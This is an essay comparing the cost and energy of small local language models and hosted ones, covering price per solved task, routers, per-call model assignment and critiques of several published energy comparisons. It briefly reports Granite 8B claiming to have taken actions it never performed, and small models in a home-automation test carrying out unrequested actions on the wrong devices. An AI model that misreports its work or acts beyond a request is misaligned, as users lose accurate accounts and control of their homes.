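A hosted model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine benchmarks. In 22% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher because it wrote about six times as many reasoning tokens. In a revised version of the paper, with 12 tasks, the share is 32%. These costs are per question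 asked, whether or not the model solved it. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues analyse cost separately from quality and use one reasoning setting per model.

Small open-weight models can cost more to use than closed models with higher list prices. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing models for tool calls, Qwen3.5 9B had a lower list price than GPT-5 nano but cost 29% more per query. In Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones.

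Some cheap models never solve the task. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2.5 each failed all 30 command-line tasks. The cost per solved task is then undefined, but Panigrahy and colleagues suggest estimating a lower limit by dividing the cost per run by the highest success rate consistent with the data. For 0 out of 30, that rate is about 12%, so a solved task costs at least as much as eight or nine runs.

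The price gap between two models can still be larger than any plausible gap in their success rates. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data agents, a task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most 5.5 cents with GLM, an open-weight model. If retries and checks were free, GLM would be cheaper per solved task even if it solved only one task for every 150 that Astra solved.

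### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that someone notices each failure, and agents often don't detect their own. Panigrahy and colleagues gave four models the same 30 conversations that required several tool calls. Granite 8B finished all 30 but solved none, sometimes stating that it had taken an action without calling the tool. It still had the second-lowest energy use per finished conversation, ahead of two models that solved more than three quarters of theirs.

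The formula also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. With a 50% success rate, the formula gives two runs per solved task. But if a user allows up to three attempts on each of 100 tasks, the model solves 50 on the first attempt and wastes 150 runs on the others, which makes four runs per solved task. Retrying the failed tasks once is an easy way to check whether further attempts help. In the grid studies, Flash-Next passed 9 of 13 tasks on the first attempt and 12 on the second, so retrying helped. Li and colleagues attribute the three new passes to different approaches rather than luck.

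Finally, it assumes the user can keep trying. Siraj and Barbati show that if every attempt is equally likely to succeed, a limit on retries changes how many tasks get solved but not the average cost per solved task. Three attempts leave 12.5% of tasks unsolved at a 50% success rate and 86% at a 5% rate. Some actions, such as a payment, allow only one attempt. None of the 15 models in Siraj and Barbati's tool-call test could handle more than about nine steps with a 90% chance of getting every step right the first time. They suggest changing such a task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible action.

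### The cost of checking

Li and colleagues say labour was the largest cost of their local agents, ahead of waiting time and electricity, but give no figure for it. Each new type of task needed its own checking script. At $40 an hour, a script that takes a day to write and test costs $320, which adds 32 cents per task if it is used for 1,000 tasks and $16 per task if it is used for 20.

If a person does the checking, every attempt adds to the bill, including the failures. Let c be the cost of checking one run, m the share of failures that the check misses, and D the damage from accepting a wrong answer. Then

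cost per correct result = cost of a passing run + (1 − p)/p × (cost of a failing run + m × D) + c/p

In an invented example, a local model costs 10 cents a run and succeeds half the time, while a hosted one costs $1 and succeeds 95% of the time. A person spends three minutes checking each run, which costs $2, and misses one failure in ten. Each missed failure costs $50 to fix.

| Cost per correct result | Local model | Hosted model |
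|---|---|---|
| Runs only | $0.20 | $1.05 |
| Runs and checking | $4.20 | $3.16 |
| Runs, checking and accepted wrong answers | $9.20 | $3.42 |

The local model is five times cheaper only if nobody has to read its answers. With the same $2 check, GLM would need about a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's success rate to be cheaper than Astra, instead of less than a hundredth.

Automatic checks sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Panigrahy and colleagues judged 31 answers by hand and found that their script had wrongly rejected three and wrongly accepted none. Wrong rejections lower the measured success rate and so make a model look more expensive per solved task than it is. In the grid studies, agents submitted five solutions, three from local models and two from hosted ones, after measuring a case in which the solution failed. For three of the five, the hidden tests did not include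 the failing condition, so a careful reader of the agent's report could have found a problem that the script missed.

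## Deciding which work a small model can take

A small model can be expensive if it fails half its tasks, but it is cheap if it gets only the tasks it nearly always solves. This requires deciding which tasks those are, either for each request as it arrives or once for each kind of work.

### A router or a fixed assignment

A router is a program, often a small model itself, that reads each request and picks the model to answer it. Its developers run every candidate model on a large set of requests, record which models succeeded on each one, and train the router to predict success on new requests. They need graded examples that resemble the requests the router will receive, and more of them whenever a candidate model changes. A router can send an easy request to the large model, which wastes money, or a hard one to the small model, which returns a wrong answer that may go unnoticed.

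A fixed assignment gives each kind of call in a program its own model. In a home-automation program, for example, sorting a request and writing code are separate calls, so a settings file can name the model for each. Each kind of call needs its own test set and a new test whenever its prompt or model changes. A fixed assignment can't move an unusually hard request to a larger model, and it doesn't help with open-ended chat, where requests of every difficulty go through the same call.

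### A million single questions

The best-known argument for routing is *Intelligence per Watt*, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised. They ran more than 20 open-weight models on about a million questions, each needing one reply, and recorded accuracy, power, energy and time on eight kinds of chip. Half of the questions are prompts that people typed into ChatGPT. Nearly all the rest are reasoning problems, and the last 38,500 come from two multiple-choice exams.

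The best single local model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions. At least one local model succeeded on 88.7%.

| Questions | Number | gpt-oss-120b | Best choice among all local models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts (WildChat) | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Reasoning problems (NaturalReasoning) | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Graduate-level exam (SuperGPQA) | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |
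| General knowledge exam (MMLU Pro) | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Plain average of the rows | | 71.4% | 88.9% | 84.2% |

The headline figures are close to the unweighted averages in the last row, so an exam of 12,000 questions seems to count as much as 500,000 chat prompts.

The 88.7% figure counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, but a user would have to know beforehand which model to ask. Some of the 88.7% is probably luck, because having many attempts raises the score by itself. Questions on the general knowledge exam have ten options, so if 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models do far better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the 88.7% is luck.

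The same effect explains why local models appear to beat hosted ones on three of the four sets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that they chose among more than 20 local models but only three hosted ones, but the comparison seems to have been more uneven than that. On those three sets, the hosted score is identical to that of the best single hosted model (GPT-5 on the reasoning problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exams), so the hosted models apparently got one attempt per question while the local ones got 20.

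Chat prompts have no answer key, so a judge model compared each reply with a reference answer and counted a tie as a success. The reference answers came from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, although Saad-Falcon and colleagues had named GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models to beat in the original announcement. Against the Qwen answers, GPT-5 scored 82% and gpt-oss-120b scored 89%. The test is therefore better for showing that a local model's reply is acceptable than for ranking models, though many chat users need only an acceptable reply.

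The reasoning figure is also uncertain. In a breakdown by field, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models could solve 63.0% of the reasoning problems, not 88.3%, and only 41% of those in architecture and engineering. They don't explain the difference. Averaging the 63.0% with the breakdown's 98.4% for chat gives 80.7%, the share of queries that their routing simulation treats as answerable locally. For ordinary single questions, 80.7% is probably a better estimate of the share that small models could answer if the best one were always chosen.

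### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

The study is named after its score, which is average accuracy divided by average power. The score rose 5.3-fold between 2023, when the best local pairing was Mixtral 8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card, and 2025, when it was gpt-oss-120b on Apple's M4 Max. Accuracy rose 3.1-fold, from 23.2% to 71.3%. Dividing each accuracy by its score gives an average power of about 293 watts in 2023 and 171 in 2025, a 1.7-fold drop that accounts for the rest of the increase. The newer hardware therefore raised the score only by drawing less power.

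Accuracy per joule is accuracy divided by the energy used per question, so it also depends on how long each answer takes. It rose 18-fold, partly because newer chips finish sooner.

A per-watt score does not account for time, so it can favour a slow device. The table shows results for one open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, on 80 command-line tasks, run on a desktop chip and on a data-centre server.

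| | Apple M4 Max | Eight Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per query | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per query | 6.6 kJ | 2.3 kJ |
| Percentage points per watt | 0.127 | 0.034 |
| Percentage points per kilojoule | 5.7 | 17.3 |

The desktop chip's accuracy per watt is 3.7 times higher, but it uses nearly three times as much energy for slightly worse results. The effect is stronger on a phone. Running Qwen3-4B, an iPhone 16 Pro drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per question, while the M4 Max drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. Calculated from the published accuracies and power, the phone's accuracy per watt is 22 times higher (the published ratio is about 7), but its accuracy per joule is only twice as high. Accuracy per watt is useful for a device limited by heat or power draw, but accuracy per joule is the right measure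 for an electricity bill or a battery.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found the M4 Max less efficient than two data-centre chips running the same models. Nvidia's B200 was 1.4 times better per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule, and a specialised chip from SambaNova was 6.5 to 7.4 times better per joule.

### The simulated saving

One simulation of routing covered a day with 80.2 million queries. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answered every query on Nvidia H200 chips in batches of 16. In the other setup, a router sent the easier queries to four small models running on M4 Max machines, one query at a time. Compared with the baseline, a perfect router saved 80.4% of the energy. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64.3% of the energy and 59.0% of the cost.

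The 64.3% is 80% of 80.4%. The simulation assumes that every routing mistake sends an easy query to the large model, which wastes energy but never produces a wrong answer. A router that is 80% accurate could also send hard queries to local models. Local models can answer 80.7% of these queries, so a router that sent them everything would choose correctly 80.7% of the time and return wrong answers to the other 19.3%.

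Trained routers can behave much like this. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes a router trained on queries, 79.3% of which needed only the smallest model. It learned to choose that model almost every time and picked the few exceptions mainly by query length. It sent 621 hard queries to the smallest model and only one query to a larger model than it needed. On medical questions, which were not in its training data, its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2%.

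The simulated energy savings also look too high. A perfect router moves 80.7% of the queries off the large model and saves 80.4% of the energy. If all queries take about the same energy on the large model, the local machines would use only 0.3% of the baseline, and each local answer would use less than half a percent of the energy of a hosted one. The simulation appears to count almost no energy for local answers, which is hard to believe because the large model has 22 billion active parameters, the local ones have between 3.6 and 14 billion, and only the large model runs in batches.

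Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving to the smaller models rather than the local hardware. They didn't simulate how much a provider would save by hosting the small models itself, but their measurements of Qwen3-8B allow a rough estimate, because dividing its accuracy by its accuracy per joule gives the energy per query.

| Where Qwen3-8B runs | Energy per query |
|---|---|
| M4 Max, one query at a time | about 15,100 J |
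| B200, one query at a time | about 6,400 J |
| B200, 64 queries at a time | about 550 J |

The local copy uses about 28 times as much energy as the hosted one running in batches of 64. It still uses about 14 times as much if the hosted figure is doubled to cover the rest of the server and the cooling, with nothing added for the rest of the local computer. Smaller batches would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. Routing easy queries to small models seems to save energy, and would probably save more if those models ran in the data centre.

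The study's energy measurements don't support the forecast that the vast majority of inference will happen locally, although *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, uses the study to support it. The forecast may still turn out to be true for reasons of price or control.

### How well routers choose

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations. Each router picked a model for each of 800 benchmark questions, and the researchers ran the chosen models themselves so that all costs were comparable. Their baseline chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the average cost matched the router's. All 14 configurations scored below this baseline, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The gap was within the margin of error for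 only one, a router the researchers had fitted to their own training data.

Part of the problem is that the hardest questions are not the ones where a large model helps most. Both models solve the easy questions and both fail the hardest, so the large model's advantage peaks in between. Wang and colleagues write the gain from using the stronger model as

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities of the stronger and weaker model, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The gain is largest when d is halfway between the two abilities. In their data, sending the hardest fifth of the questions to the large model gave accuracy 6.3 points lower than sending the next-hardest fifth.

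Difficulty is also hard to judge from the question alone. In one study, researchers trained their own difficulty predictor, and ten times as much training data did not make it better at ranking questions from unfamiliar sources.

A router has little to gain when the cheap model is already good. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Sending a random tenth of the questions to Opus would more than triple the bill and add 0.16 points. The gap is wider with gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a laptop. But when Wang and colleagues used it in place of Flash, even a router that knew every question's true difficulty did worse than random routing at every budget. The hardest questions tend to have the longest answers, so they cost the most to send to the large model.

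Their tests use English benchmark questions with single replies, and each model answered each question only once, so results on real traffic may differ. But other work from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on over 400,000 results from 33 models. Most methods performed alike, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All did far worse than always choosing the right model. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) suggests this is because routers learn which models are strongest overall and hardly change their choices on hard queries, where the right model is often a different one. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar data when cost didn't matter. The paper also warns that some of the apparent room for improvement may be chance, since a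 model that failed a question once might pass it on a second try.

### One model for each kind of call

The home-automation study by Kasnesis and colleagues tests a fixed assignment with seven local models and two hosted ones. A device-control answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the requested actions, because in a house an unwanted action is worse than no action.

| Kind of call | Cases | Best local model for it | Gemma4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
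|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests by type | 36 | Qwen3.5 4B, 91.7% | 91.7% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Classifying management requests | 28 | Gemma4 E4B, 96.4% | 96.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Controlling devices | 116 | Gemma4 12B, 95.7% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| Planning automations | 50 | Gemma4 26B, 88.0% | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing code | 50 | Gemma4 12B, 84.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
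| All | 280 | 91.8% | 90.7% | 89.6% | 95.4% |

In the earlier paired tests, Gemma4 26B, the best all-round local model, differed clearly from the hosted models only at writing code. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5 4B was worse than the 2B version at controlling devices, and Gemma4 26B was worse than the 12B version at writing code.

When writing code, the models had to use the framework's own functions, some of which work differently from ordinary Python. Gemma4 26B matched the hosted models on five of the twelve kinds of function, including publishing messages and storing data. Most of its shortfall came from functions that wait for events or collect readings over time, where it passed 50% to 71% of cases and both hosted models passed all of them. Each of these groups has only three to seven cases, but the results suggest that a developer could split code writing further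 and keep part of it local.

Based on the results, the researchers decided to use hosted models for planning and writing code, and local models for everything else. They then tested three configurations on a working installation with 46 requests. One researcher judged whether each request had the intended effect, whether anything else changed, and whether the reply was true. They left out three requests that failed because of faults outside the models.

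| Configuration | Requests handled correctly | Hosted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Everything hosted | 39 of 43 | $2.47 |
| Planning and code hosted, the rest local | 39 of 43 | $0.70 |
| Everything local | 35 of 43 | $0 |

Hosting only two kinds of call did as well as hosting everything, at 28% of the cost. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one building, and the judge knew which configuration was running. The test also can't show that running everything locally is worse, since a gap of four requests could easily be chance. The saving depends on whether the program caches its longest prompt, the device list. By the earlier estimates for the 280 test cases, hosting only planning and code would save 82% of the bill without caching but only about 40% with it.

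A fixed assignment still contains a kind of router, because the program's first call classifies each request as a command, an automation or conversation. A mistake there sends the request down the wrong path whichever models come later. The fully hosted configuration treated "in two minutes turn off the livingroom lights" as conversation and did nothing, while both configurations with a local model in that first step handled it correctly.

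Writing code also mattered less in the live test than in the benchmark. The program matched several requests to ready-made recipes without using a model to write code. For two other requests, the generated code failed because of a bug in the framework.

### Failures that an average hides

An average score doesn't show whether a model does too much or too little. Of the 116 device-control requests, 77 were possible and 39 were impossible. Kasnesis and colleagues reported the two groups separately, and among small models with similar overall scores, some did too much and others too little.

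| Model | Overall score | Correct on 77 possible requests | Acted on 39 impossible requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.1% | 59 | 26 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 56.0% | 60 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.9% | 20 | 0 |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 87% of the requests for devices that weren't there, so if asked to turn off a missing television, it might switch off something else. Qwen3.5 4B never acted on an impossible request, but it also returned no action for 56 of the 77 possible ones. Gemma4 E2B has the higher overall scores, but it would be dangerous in charge of a lock, while Qwen3.5 4B would be annoying but safe.

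Letting the model name only devices that exist is a common safeguard, but it would not have helped much here. Of the 70 commands the models issued in response to impossible requests, 53 named a real device in the building that was not the one requested. A better safeguard would check whether the named device is the one the user asked for, or require the user's confirmation before an action that is hard to undo.

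Large hosted models can also mishandle impossible requests. When asked to turn on the lights when the living-room door opened, the fully hosted configuration switched on every light in the house, while the local configurations replied that the building had no door sensor. Sonnet 5 also correctly refused to plan only one of five impossible automations, tying with the smallest local model for the worst score. These samples are tiny, but they suggest reporting results on impossible requests separately for hosted models too.

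### Work with many steps

Agent work is much harder to split between local and hosted models than single questions are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' original announcement left out agent tasks, on which they said local models trail the best hosted ones by up to 45 percentage points. The revised study adds a small test, in which the best result on the desktop chip was 14.2% on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools.

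The program around the model accounts for part of that gap. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular personal-assistant programs built around hosted models. They then moved the small model, unchanged, to their own framework and adapted the prompts, tools, memory and serving settings to it.

| Program and test | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Qwen3.5-9B swapped in | Qwen3.5-9B with adapted settings |
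|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, PinchBench (everyday assistant tasks) | 96.0% | 62.3% | 88.4% |
| OpenClaw, GAIA | 58.0% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| Hermes Agent, PinchBench | 93.5% | 68.7% | 87.9% |
| Hermes Agent, GAIA | 55.1% | 22.4% | 40.8% |

Adapting the settings recovered 77% of the loss on the everyday tasks and a little over half of it on GAIA. The rest of the GAIA gap was attributed to the limits of a 9-billion-parameter model. So someone who tests a small model by swapping it into a program written for a large one will probably underrate it.

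A large hosted model can also read logs of a small model's failures and propose changes, including extra training. In one test, each change was kept only if it improved results on held-out examples, and the best version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 100% on PinchBench. The hosted model is used only once, in advance, and the assistant then runs locally. The held-out examples came partly from standard benchmarks, so gains on a user's own work may be smaller.

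The length of a task seems to matter more than whether it uses tools. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 16 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The best open-weight model matched GPT-5 overall. GPT-5 did better only on long plans with constraints that the model had to track throughout, and neither model was reliable on those. Hosted models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so their advantage on long tasks is probably larger now. In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) ran agents on personal devices and found that fully local ones generally succeeded less often and took longer than hosted ones, especially when several ran at once. Saad-Falcon and Narayan review two years of this work in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, and describe chat and simple lookups as nearly solved on local machines, while web-browsing agents and coding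 still favour the cloud.

Work can be divided between small and large models by step instead of by task. For *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) built a program that scores each action a small model proposes and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model.

| Who takes the steps | Multi-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% |
| One model chosen for each task at the start | 57% |
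| Random 30% of actions go to the larger model | 60% |
| Most doubtful 30% of actions go to the larger model | 69% |
| Larger model only | 82% |

Judging a proposed action worked better than judging the request, perhaps because the action shows signs of trouble. The test used a small set of scripted tasks and one family of models, the larger of which had only 7 billion parameters.

These figures also exclude the cost of switching models partway through a task. The larger model has none of the conversation in its cache, so it must read it all. For a history of 86,200 tokens, the average length of an agentic request on OpenRouter, this costs 17 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, compared with less than a cent when the history is cached. Switching to a hosted model also sends the user's data to a provider, which defeats the purpose of running a model locally for confidentiality. Han and Saikumar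 found that both the cost of mixed systems and the data they expose depend on how the agents divide the work and what they share.

Another method, used in the Minions project, has a hosted model break a question about a long document into small subtasks. A local model carries these out on separate pieces of the text, and the hosted model combines the results. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that this kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy on such questions at 5.7 times lower cost. The method suits documents because the pieces are independent, whereas the steps of an agent's task usually depend on one another.

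An individual user has no trained router or test set and has to judge each task by intuition, which is why Hegghammer mostly avoids his local model. He gives it only simple jobs, uses a hosted open-weight model for the rest, and switches to an OpenAI model on the rare occasions when the open-weight model does poorly.

He could instead try the local model first and send only its failures to the provider. If p is the chance that the local model succeeds, this is cheaper when

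cost of the local attempt + cost of checking it < p × price of the hosted attempt

This assumes he would accept the hosted answer without checking it. By his estimate, p is about 0.7, and the hosted model he prefers costs about 26 cents a task, so the local attempt and the check together have to cost less than 18 cents. For someone whose time is worth $40 an hour, that is 16 seconds of attention. If the hosted model were Claude Fable, which costs $7.63 a task by the figures he cites, the limit would be eight minutes.

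## Checking a published comparison

Most published comparisons of local and hosted models include enough figures for a reader to redo the calculations. The first step is to check that the results follow from the paper's own numbers, because a result that doesn't is wrong even if the data are good. The next step is to look for an independent measurement of the same thing.

The gap between two studies' energy figures also has to be large to show a real difference between models. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, one giving about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other 3,600. A gap of less than about sixfold could therefore come from the methods alone.

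### A graphics chip against a whole data centre

*A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that talks to patients before a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. A small classifier matches medical questions to answers that clinicians have approved, and an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop handles the small talk. The laptop used 33.65 Wh for 200 small-talk replies, or 0.168 Wh each. The results table lists this beside Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt, so the local model seems to use 30% less energy.

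The local figure covers only the laptop's graphics chip, while Google's also covers processors, idle machines and cooling. Which figure is lower depends on which parts each one includes.

| What the figures cover | Local reply | Gemini prompt | Local divided by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: graphics chip against everything | 0.168 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 0.7 |
| Chips only, all of Google's data centres | 0.168 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 1.2 |
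| Chips only, Google's most efficient tenth | 0.168 Wh | 0.10 Wh | 1.7 |
| Everything, with a third added for the rest of the laptop | 0.22 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 0.9 |

Sato and colleagues mention the 0.10 Wh figure themselves and warn readers not to "over-interpret as like-for-like". The warning is sound, but people who see only the two numbers copied into a slide won't see it.

The replies also differ in length. The local model wrote one sentence of at most 60 tokens. Google does not publish the length of its median reply, but Oviedo and colleagues use a median of 300 tokens for ordinary chat. If energy grows in proportion to length, a local reply of 300 tokens would take at least 0.84 Wh.

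Another flaw makes the local model look less efficient. A reply of 0.168 Wh is 606 joules, so each token took at least 10 joules, about four times what a model of similar size used on the home graphics card that Zähl and colleagues tested. The model probably ran with little or no quantization, because it filled 13.3 GiB of graphics memory and a 4-bit copy would need only about 5 GiB. At the home card's 2.48 joules per token, the same reply would take about 0.04 Wh. Because the corrections are this large and go in both directions, the comparison with Google can't show which side uses less energy.

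The paper's main energy claim compares the classifier with the small-talk model on the same laptop, using the same sensor, so it doesn't depend on Google. But Sato and colleagues give two values for the classifier's energy use, 1.0 mWh per question in the text and 2.2 mWh in the table, so it uses either 170 or 76 times less energy than the small-talk model. Each question takes a tenth of a second, so these values imply an average power of 36 or 80 watts. Both are plausible for that chip, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which value is right.

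### A wrong unit, and sharing counted differently

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) argues that nearly all AI answers should come from personal computers and office workstations. It calculates that local machines use a tenth to a fifth of the energy per query that the cloud uses. Vinjam has patents pending on parts of the proposed system.

Their example is a 70-billion-parameter model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500. A server with eight H100 chips draws 5,600 watts for 2.2 seconds, which they print as 3.42 milliwatt-hours. The correct unit is watt-hours:

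5,600 W × 2.2 s ÷ 3,600 = 3.42 Wh

The same unit error runs through the whole table, so every figure is a thousand times too small but the ratios between them are unaffected. The error therefore doesn't invalidate the claimed advantage, but the table's handling of shared machines does.

| Setup | Power × time | Result | Energy they print, with the unit corrected | Energy per query, sharing counted once |
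|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 chips | 5,600 W × 2.2 s | 3.42 Wh | 3.42 Wh | 3.42 Wh |
| One H100 shared by 32 users | 21 W × 17.6 s | 0.10 Wh | 3.3 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| One MI300X shared by 10 users | 720 W × 3.9 s | 0.78 Wh | 0.078 Wh | 0.78 Wh |
| Two RTX 4090 cards shared by 4 users | 700 W × 5.8 s | 1.13 Wh | 0.28 Wh | 1.13 Wh |
| Apple M4 Max, one user | 40 W × 46.9 s | 0.52 Wh | 0.52 Wh | 0.52 Wh |
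| Apple M4 Pro, one user | 22 W × 83.3 s | 0.51 Wh | 0.51 Wh | 0.51 Wh |

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 21 watts is already one user's share among 32 users. Vinjam and Narukulla then multiply the result by 32, which cancels the sharing. For the office machines, they count the sharing twice. The MI300X row gives a speed of 380 tokens a second for a model whose file is 38 GB. If each user got that speed, the chip would have to read 14 terabytes a second, nearly three times what it can. The 380 tokens must therefore be the total for all ten users, so the energy should not be divided by ten again.

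The row for eight H100s assumes no batching. Its 680 tokens a second works out to 85 per chip, about what one chip produces for a single user. In the benchmark that Oviedo and colleagues use, a server with eight H100s produces 14,630 tokens a second from a model of this size.

If sharing is counted once in every row, a query uses about 0.10 Wh in the cloud and 0.52 Wh on a Mac. The Mac still uses 2.5 times as much energy if the cloud figure is doubled to cover the rest of the server and the cooling.

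The table also gives the M4 Max a speed of 32 tokens a second with this model, although Vinjam and Narukulla calculate in their introduction that it can generate only 10 to 11. The table treats the 1,000 input tokens as if the machine processed them as slowly as it writes output, which makes every query look too slow. For the M4 Max the two errors nearly cancel, because writing 500 tokens at 10.5 a second takes 48 seconds, close to the 46.9 in the table. Only the second error applies to the shared H100. Writing 500 tokens takes it about 6 seconds instead of 17.6, so the energy per query falls to about 0.03 Wh plus a little for the input. That is close to the 0.04 to 0.05 Wh that other researchers measured for Llama 3.1 70B in full batches.

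The headline saving of 19 TWh a year relies on another pair of per-query figures, neither of which appears in the table. A billion people asking 30 questions a day make about 11 trillion queries a year. At that volume, the paper's totals of 21.9 TWh for all-cloud use and 2.9 TWh for all-local use imply 2 Wh and 0.26 Wh per query. Using 0.10 Wh, doubled, for the cloud and 0.52 Wh for a Mac, the cloud would use about 2.3 TWh a year and the Macs 5.7 TWh.

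### Electricity against a price list

Varol, Kołodziej and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, asked models yes-or-no questions about air quality and temperature, such as whether a room is comfortable to work in. Phi-4-mini ran on an ordinary laptop with an RTX 2060 graphics chip. With the most helpful version of the prompt, it answered 97.4% of the indoor questions correctly, compared with 95.8% for the hosted GPT-5.4 mini. They reported that a thousand calls cost $0.000643 locally and $0.321 with the hosted model, 499 times as much.

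The arithmetic is right. The local figure is based on 80 watts for about 0.22 seconds per call, at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 80 watts comes from a specification sheet, but an error there would hardly matter, since even at twice the power 100,000 calls would cost only 13 cents. The main problem is that the local figure leaves out the cost of the laptop, while the hosted price includes the provider's hardware.

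If the laptop costs $1,000, lasts three years and draws 15 watts around the clock, its fixed cost is 96 cents a day. The table adds this to the electricity and compares the total with the cost of three hosted models. GPT-6 Luna was not in the study, so its accuracy on these questions is unknown. Its column assumes the study's 422 input tokens and one output token per call.

| Calls a day | Local, electricity only | Local, with the laptop | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-6 Luna |
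|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.0006 | $0.96 | $0.32 | $0.11 | $0.04 |
| 4,320 | $0.003 | $0.96 | $1.39 | $0.46 | $0.18 |
| 100,000 | $0.06 | $1.02 | $32.10 | $10.70 | $4.27 |

The middle row is for one question a minute about each of three rooms, the number of indoor spaces in the study. At that rate the laptop is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini but costs twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 94.3%. By the break-even formula, the laptop becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini at about 3,000 calls a day and cheaper than GPT-6 Luna at about 23,000. At 100,000 calls a day it is about 31 times cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, so the conclusion holds for a very busy system, though the ratio is far below the original 499. The original ratio is closer to the truth for someone with a spare laptop.

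The accuracy figures also need care. Varol and colleagues generate the correct answers from fixed limits, such as the highest acceptable level of a pollutant. A program applies the same limits to write a line in the helpful prompt, for example "Air quality safety status: unsafe", so the model mostly has to match the question to that line. Given only the raw readings and the limits, Phi-4-mini scored 50% indoors, the same as guessing. A few lines of code could answer questions from a fixed list, so a model is useful here when people word the questions themselves.

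### One assumed rate for every hosted model

Leitch's study of cause-and-effect diagrams has an appendix on energy. It gives 1.6 Wh per query for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, although they took 17, 51 and 42 seconds to answer. The figures are identical because Leitch multiplied a rate from the literature, 2 Wh per thousand output tokens, by an assumed 800 tokens for each model. He did not measure any of them.

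One energy rate can't fit both a small model and a flagship. The server-power formula, with the throughputs that Oviedo and colleagues collected, gives about 0.13 Wh for 800 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8 Wh on DeepSeek-R1. Leitch's rate is reasonable for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 but could be more than ten times too high for a small one. His energy per correct answer ranks the hosted models only by their pass rates because he applies the same rate to all of them.

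The local figures are also partly assumed. Each is the measured time multiplied by 140 watts, a published estimate for the Mac Studio, plus 2% for cooling. Kimi K2.5 took 150 seconds per query, which gives the 5.9 Wh in the table. Leitch calls the appendix a scenario analysis and puts the uncertainty in the cloud figures at 50% either way. Anywhere in that range, the local models still use more energy per query, which fits what others have measured on batched servers.

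The result has little to do with small models, though. Leitch lists Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 at about 671 billion parameters. The only small model in the energy table is GLM-5, which he lists at about 9 billion parameters and 6 GB. It took 230 seconds per query.

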